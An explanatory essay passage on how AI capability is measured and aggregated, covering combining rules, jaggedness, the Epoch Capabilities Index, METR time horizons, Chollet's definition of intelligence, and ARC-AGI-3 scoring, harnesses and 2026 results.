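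## Combining many scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten ability scores, which average 57%. The lowest, for storing long-term memories, is 0%. Reporting either number as GPT-5's total means taking a position on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

An average is compensatory, because ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. The minimum is non-compensatory, because extra points in mathematics can't raise it when memory is the lowest score. The geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) lets strengths make up for moderate weaknesses but falls to zero if any score is zero, so it also gives GPT-5 a total of 0%.

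IQ tests also add up their parts, but the choice of rule for combining scores matters less for them, because a person who is strong in one ability is usually at least passable in the others. When scores range from 0% to 100% across abilities, the overall score depends largely on the rule.

### How much a strength can make up for

In October 2025 Fourati proposed looking at a whole range of rules instead of choosing one. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

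*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where the exponent *p* sets how far strengths can compensate. Take a system with two scores, 100 and 25. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 62.5. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, 50, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 40. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 25. A system with equal scores gets the same total at every *p*.

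Fourati's coherence measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. His inputs for GPT-5 average 58%, one percentage point above the sum of the ten scores. The table compares GPT-5 with two imaginary systems, one perfect at nine abilities and hopeless at the tenth, the other scoring 40% on all ten.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Nine scores of 100%, one of 0% | Ten scores of 40% |
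|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 90% | 40% |
| Coherence measure | 24% | 38% | 40% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Fourati argues that a system with no long-term memory can't be general, whatever its average score, and that CHC theory supports this because human abilities depend on one another. The first point is a reasonable view of what "general" means, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Abilities correlate across people, but that doesn't show how to score someone whose abilities are uneven, and the IQ tests that follow CHC theory use totals in which a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another.

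The table also shows a drawback of the coherence measure. It ranks a system that is mediocre at everything slightly above one that matches a well-educated adult in nine abilities out of ten, though an employer who needed only those nine abilities would prefer the second.

One weak ability can dominate the coherence measure. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that was identical except that it scored 30% for storing memories. Its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its coherence measure would more than double, to about 54%. A grader's decision about whether saved notes count as memory would therefore affect the coherence measure far more than the average used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

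Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% only because he replaces any zero with one millionth so that the formulas don't break down. The true value is 0%. Replacing zeros with 1% would have given about 39%, and with one trillionth about 4%. The coherence measure depends much less on this choice and would still be about 22% without any replacement.

The more finely a test divides abilities, the more likely it is that one of them will score zero. GPT-5's 60% for hearing averages full marks for recognising speech, partial marks for voices and zero for rhythm, music and the sounds within words. The geometric mean of those parts is close to zero. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper limit on GPT-5's general competence. But if a tester split every ability into enough parts and let no strength make up for a weakness, most people would score near zero too.

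Fourati offers outside support for GPT-5's score of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of a human standard are different quantities, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

The choice of rule can also change a ranking. Fourati applied the measure to 17 published benchmark scores for each of four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, not far below its plain average of 72%. GPT-5.1 had a higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% against 56.5%, but Claude had the higher geometric mean, about 42% against 40%. The main reason is a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

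### Measuring unevenness itself

Morris and colleagues keep level and unevenness apart. They treat the floor, the level a system reaches across all its abilities, as the measure of generality, and report a separate jaggedness index for how far its scores spread. They first turn each score *xᵢ* into a z-score against people, and then limit it to the range from −*C* to *C* so that one enormous strength can't swamp everything else:

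*z′ᵢ* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*))

Here *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the human average and standard deviation on task *i*, and *C* might be 3. The index is the standard deviation of these z-scores around their own mean *z̄′*:

*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*z′ᵢ* − *z̄′*)²)

An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people on all *N* tasks, so a system that is equally bad at everything also gets 0. The paper's worked example uses the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

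| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z-score | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between their scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.5. Morris and colleagues say that a fall of about 0.6 in *J* would mean Gemini was becoming smoother.

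Some of that fall comes from the baselines, which mix expert contestants with online workers. Raising the workers' standard deviation from 22.8 points to 33, the lowest value consistent with their scores, changes the two indexes to about 1.35 and 0.98 and shrinks the fall from 0.6 to less than 0.4.

Both tests also have maximum scores. A perfect result gives a z-score of 2.50 on the 15-question mathematics contest and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that got everything right would have a *J* of 0.47, and it would look uneven only because the contest has a higher maximum z-score. Gemini's mathematics score was already close to the maximum, so any large improvement had to come from the puzzles and lower *J*.

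Even an ordinary person would have an index of about 0.7 over ten abilities if those abilities correlated 0.5 with one another. For two such abilities, about 7% of people would have a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 380 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Taken at face value, Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness would be unusual but not rare in a person.

### Linking benchmarks into one index

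Both methods need a score for every ability, but developers test each model on only some benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave its method, which adapts item response theory by treating each benchmark as if it were a single item. They assume that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

where *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the S-shaped curve that ADeLe also uses, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

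Suppose two benchmarks both have *α* = 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%. Since σ(0) is 0.50 and σ(2) is 0.88, B is 2 units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and a third model, C, scores 50%. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, C is 1 unit above B. C is therefore 3 units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

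The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and a model's value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value.

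Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, when the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can do.

The index assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so a model that is excellent in one field may rank low, as Epoch AI acknowledges. People are also hard to place on the scale. Most people do very well on puzzles like those of ARC-AGI but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both kinds of test.

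In the summer of 2026, researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities and added nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of abilities replaces the single capability in the logistic curve. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended most on them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests. The new version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with a single ability.

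By late August the best models had passed every human group in science, had roughly matched a skilled generalist on long tasks, and were probably above the average person but below experts in fluid intelligence. The four separate indices show that whether machines had passed people depends on the ability and the human group, which a single index would have hidden.

The science result is less impressive than it looks, because GPQA Diamond mostly measures knowledge that few people have outside their own field. Skilled generalists score 22% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing. The older question-answering tests allow no comparison with current models, because nobody has run most of them on a leading model.

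The four-ability version also rests on more assumptions. Only 6% of the table had scores, and without added constraints, repeated runs disagreed about what the abilities were. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, and to nudge the estimates for each new release in a model family above those for the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The weighted sum also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge, so the data don't show which version is right.

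### Human time as a unit

A score such as 150 means little to anyone outside the field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a length of time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

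The tasks are mostly pieces of software work that a program can mark. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks that didn't work, often because too few people succeeded, and an expert's estimate stands in. METR then fits a curve for each model:

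log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, *P* is one half, so the left side is zero and log₂(*t*) = *α*/*β*. If *α* is 6 and *β* is 1, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on the original plot doubled every four months. That series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on November 20, adds in its full title that these capabilities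 "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Models did worse on the tasks that need judgement. They designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

At its 50% horizon, a model mostly solves some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If the attempts were independent, all of them would succeed or all would fail about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than it would be if every attempt were a coin toss.

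The horizon, like any human baseline, depends on which people set the times. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme case. It defines the horizon differently, based on where a model's success curve crosses the human one, and gets a result of more than 800,000 years. If well-paid engineers did about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's did, the same definition would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

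### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both graphs show much the same thing with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis has meaningful intervals. If so, a model that scores higher is still probably better, but the scores can't show how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

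His case against the ECI begins with its logistic curve, on which a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts as 2 units of capability and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as another 2. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, which fitted the scores just as well. It explained 87% of their variation, compared with 86% for the logistic curve. On the straight line, the first rise is almost four times as big as the second, so the equal steps come from the choice of curve rather than from the data.

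Lewis concedes that this affects details more than the broad trend. He thinks the larger problem is that every benchmark's curve must have the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. There is no obvious reason for chess puzzles and chemistry questions to share a shape. If each benchmark could have its own, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

The benchmarks also change over time. Test makers design new ones to separate the models of the day, because a test that every model passes or fails can't distinguish them. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. METR's set also joins a group of very short tasks to a group of longer ones, and models began to move from the first to the second at about the same time. If the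 longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration on both the ECI and the time horizon. Both measures speed up in 2024, but they may not be the two independent confirmations that many people take them to be. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since real acceleration combined with better benchmarks could also produce the steeper slopes.

Joining the groups can lower a model's horizon even when the model succeeds at more tasks. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Giving every model the same slope should largely prevent this, because extra successes then shift the curve without tilting it much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope also predicts unseen results better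 on 11 of their 12 measures.

Time does at least have a true zero and real units, so an hour is always twice half an hour, but Lewis objects that hours of human work aren't units of ability. Opus 4.6 gained 426 minutes on Opus 4.5, more than the 293 minutes from all earlier progress, yet few people believe that one update was a bigger advance than everything before it. The comparison looks far more sensible in doublings, with about 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and about 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially largely because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Equal steps of ability would then repeatedly double the horizon.

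The most technical reply tests one of the assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for the models, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people take. The relationship was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes people 25 minutes was barely more difficult for the models than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

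That supports Lewis, since equal multiples weren't equal steps. It also shows that researchers can find and correct such distortions. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into time, the results almost matched METR's original plot after rescaling. METR's straight line had, by luck, recovered a reasonable measure of ability, though it was labelled a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's method still relies on the logistic curve, so it can't answer Lewis's objection to the curve. Its units are the odds of solving tasks like METR's, and Lewis thinks such scales measure properly but measure the wrong thing.

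A second reply is that the trend holds despite errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty of averages based on a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time, but this hasn't been tested. The analysis is good evidence that horizons have been doubling at a steady rate, but it doesn't show how much improvement a doubling represents.

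In other replies, posted beneath the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader said that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees. Another pointed out that temperature had the same problem. Scales based on the behaviour of a gas and on electrical conductivity can agree at 0 and 100 degrees and disagree everywhere else, so scientists had to settle on one. Lewis had himself used thermometers as an example of how such a problem could be solved, but physicists had a theory of heat, and there is no comparable theory of intelligence yet.

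Commenters on *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier post about similar graphs, propose using general scales like ADeLe's. ADeLe's levels have defined steps, but those definitions are also conventions.

The dispute matters most when somebody divides one rate of progress by another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main figure, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

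That interval covers statistical error but not the choice of scale. Suppose an index rises 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, and that every 5 points doubles the time horizon. A model that starts at one hour reaches 4 hours after the first year and about 56 after the second. Progress in the second year was 1.9 times as fast measured in index points or doublings, and about 17 times as fast measured in hours. Both figures are correct, but a reader who quotes 1.9 as the speed-up in AI capability is assuming that the index is the right scale. METR also relied on interviews and on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

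Some uses of the index, such as predicting benchmark scores, avoid the problem. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. Stretching the top half of the scale would stretch the curves with it and leave the expected scores unchanged.

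## Testing how efficiently a system learns something new

Every total in the previous section is based on abilities a system already has. Goldfeder and colleagues instead proposed measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, and ARC Prize builds its tests on a similar idea. Practising in advance should inflate this kind of measure less, and people don't have to agree on a list of ten abilities first. But someone still has to define what counts as learning quickly and choose the tasks.

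### Universal intelligence

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every possible one. They described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their score for an agent *π* is

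Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and perfect play in it adds as much to the sum as perfect play in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs.

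Nobody can calculate this score, because finding *K* means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general method for identifying which ones. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated the score for some simple agents by testing them on randomly generated programs. This avoids calculating *K*, but researchers still have to choose a programming language.

The choice of language, or reference machine, is the more serious problem. The rules of chess might take thousands of bits in one language and a single instruction in a language designed for chess. The two lengths can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between the languages, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on the length of its description. A 100-bit translator therefore allows the weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015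 that for any computable agent, even one that ignores everything it observes, some reference machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. Choosing a sensible language therefore requires deciding which tasks matter.

### What a skill cost to acquire

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a different objection to universal intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC test. Universal intelligence counts an agent's rewards no matter how the agent gained the ability to earn them. A chess program that stored the best move for every position would collect the full reward for chess without learning anything. Legg and Hutter's measure partly addresses this, because it counts rewards from the agent's first move, so a slow learner loses some of them. But it makes no deduction for knowledge the agent has at the start.

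Chollet also saw little use in averaging performance over all possible environments. He argued that human intelligence is suited to the human world, and that a useful test should compare machines with people on tasks that people can do.

He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* still uses the definition. Efficiency depends on two costs. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the learner practised. Without its refinements, Chollet's formula is the average over tasks of

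value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

For example, Ana, Ben and Carla all learn the same card game to the same standard, with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Ana starts with 0.1 of the information she needs and picks up 0.1 by playing, so she scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. Ben also starts with 0.1 but needs 0.4 of experience, so he scores 1. Carla learns in as few rounds as Ana, but only because she already knew a similar game. Her priors are 0.4 and her experience is 0.1, so she also scores 1. Counting only rounds would rank Carla equal to Ana.

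Chollet measures information by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his score exactly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. Their designers try to keep priors and experience low for every test-taker and compare performance.

### The grid puzzles

The rules of ARC-AGI-1's coloured-grid puzzles use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to others should not help.

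The puzzles stayed hard for five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of a private set by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best team of 2024 reached 53.5% with a system that kept training during the test. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 then did better than the average online worker.

ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best scored 24%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

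ARC Prize doubts that all of this rise reflects better learning. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. No test item leaks, as it would in ordinary contamination, but the model has little left to learn when a new puzzle appears. ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says this has happened with both tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

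Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt included neither the code nor the name of the test. The model had clearly been trained on a lot of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score. In Chollet's terms, the model's priors had grown, and the percentage of puzzles solved isn't adjusted for them.

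### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning means or what the keys do. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

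The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. After that, pressing keys at random should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, a limit set by ARC Prize. The studio also compared the games with one another, and two were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

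| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration; anyone can play |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

Scores from different sets of games are not comparable. The public games are easier for people and machines, and developers can study them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The organization never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. The semi-private set carries a small risk of leaks, because testing a commercial model requires sending the games to its developer's servers.

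### From actions to a score

An action is a move sent to the game. Thinking doesn't count, however long it takes. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without squaring, the slowest would score 10%, but ARC Prize wanted systems that try everything to score almost nothing. To save money, it also stops a system in official runs once it has used five times the baseline. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and the system that needed 100 actions would actually score zero.

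Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that plays the first four at human speed and fails the last scores 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average across all games.

ARC Prize changed two of the rules in April. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the change. In at least one game, the number of moves needed to finish a level depended on an early guess, so a very fast player might only have been lucky. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%.

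The baseline is now the median number of actions among the players who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. The maximum score for a level is now 115%. The technical report's formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, and ARC Prize's documentation both give the cap as 115% after squaring.

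Under the new rules, a system can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a 100% score means it has. For example, a system might take twice as many actions as the baseline on the first of five levels, scoring 25%, but reach the 115% cap on the other four. Its weighted average would be (1 × 0.25 + 14 × 1.15)/15, or 109%, which counts as 100% for the game.

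### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means, as with ARC-AGI-2, that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, and most people did not finish most games. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were finished. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

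The baseline leaves out the people who failed a level, so a score of 100% means roughly matching a typical successful player on every level. Few people manage that. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The formula is only as informative as its baseline. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a version of it to another test, AGI Maze, using 70% of the permitted number of steps as the reference. A system that uses every permitted step scores 0.7², or 49%. The score still rewards using fewer steps, but it compares the system with a fixed share of the step limit instead of with people.

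Even with a good baseline, the score covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts experience, measured in actions, but not priors. A system that had trained on thousands of similar games would be like Carla, but the formula would score it like Ana. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping the test games private and unlike the public ones, but developers can still invent their own games to train on. Outsiders can't check how much any laboratory has done this.

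The score also doesn't include the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The scores of 2026

When ARC Prize launched the test in March, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder reported first-day scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The April version of the technical report lists their scores as 0.40%, 0.20%, 0.50% and 0.10%, respectively. The new rules can only raise a score, so they don't explain why GPT-5.4's fell, but differences this small mean little. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

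The table shows official scores on the semi-private set. A provider adapter is a harness that uses the memory features a model's developer supplies.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
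| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize published on December 4. ARC Prize's results page lists one figure per model without naming the harness, and for these recent models it is the higher one. Its rise from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 99.95% for GPT-6 therefore compares scores from two different harnesses, as did the widely shared comparison after Astra's launch. With the same harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

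At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model makes no progress until it understands a game, and then usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to finish games but waste moves, so that efficiency would continue to distinguish people from machines.

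The ARC Prize competition uses the fully private set, and its entrants build systems specifically for the test, so its results belong in a separate list. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% needed for that test's grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative won with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system ran on open-source AI without internet access. It also came second on ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs. These results reflect the builders' skill as much as the machine's, because specialists designed the systems for a known kind of problem.

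### The model or the model with its harness

In the standard harness, a model sees the current screen, along with a record of its earlier moves and short replies. After each move, the harness discards the long private reasoning that the model did before replying. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most about 40 screens. A good player can take 50 moves to finish a single level, so the start of a level can drop out of the record before the model finishes it.

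OpenAI noticed this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, and changed two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the old part of the record instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model alone, because the score also depends on settings, prompts and the design of the harness.

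Some of the coverage then compared scores from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. If the settings had helped by the same factor on the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22% there, less than Opus 5.

OpenAI's finding also casts some doubt on the March scores, since ARC Prize had tested those models the same way. But tripling GPT-5.4's score of 0.26% still gives less than 1%, so the models of the time probably could barely play the games.

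Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, where it had scored zero without help. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. Only 2 of 14 people finished that game, but ten completed at least six of its nine levels, so zero was a real failure. ARC Prize concluded that a harness made for particular games measures the intelligence of the people who made it. The official leaderboard would therefore give every model the same minimal prompt and no tools, on the view that a future AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding".

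In his July reply to OpenAI, Chollet set a slightly different rule. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. By that rule, OpenAI's two settings are fair, because they contain nothing about the games. The Decoder read his reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

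When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Even with no reasoning effort, the model did far better than it did with maximum effort in the standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain may come mostly from keeping a usable record of the game. On the games that both versions solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

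ARC Prize now publishes both figures and says they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The rankings can differ, as when Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 points with adapters.

The 62.7% reflects both the model and the standard harness, which also makes decisions about memory. The harness tests how well a model can write notes that it will later have to rely on without remembering anything else. This skill may matter for work that lasts longer than any model's memory. But the human testers didn't have to rely on notes, because they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. The match still isn't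 exact, since a model can have the text of recent screens in its context, while a person has to remember them.

Comparing a model with people is harder to justify when its harness lets it write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one such harness, PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

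### Two verdicts on Astra

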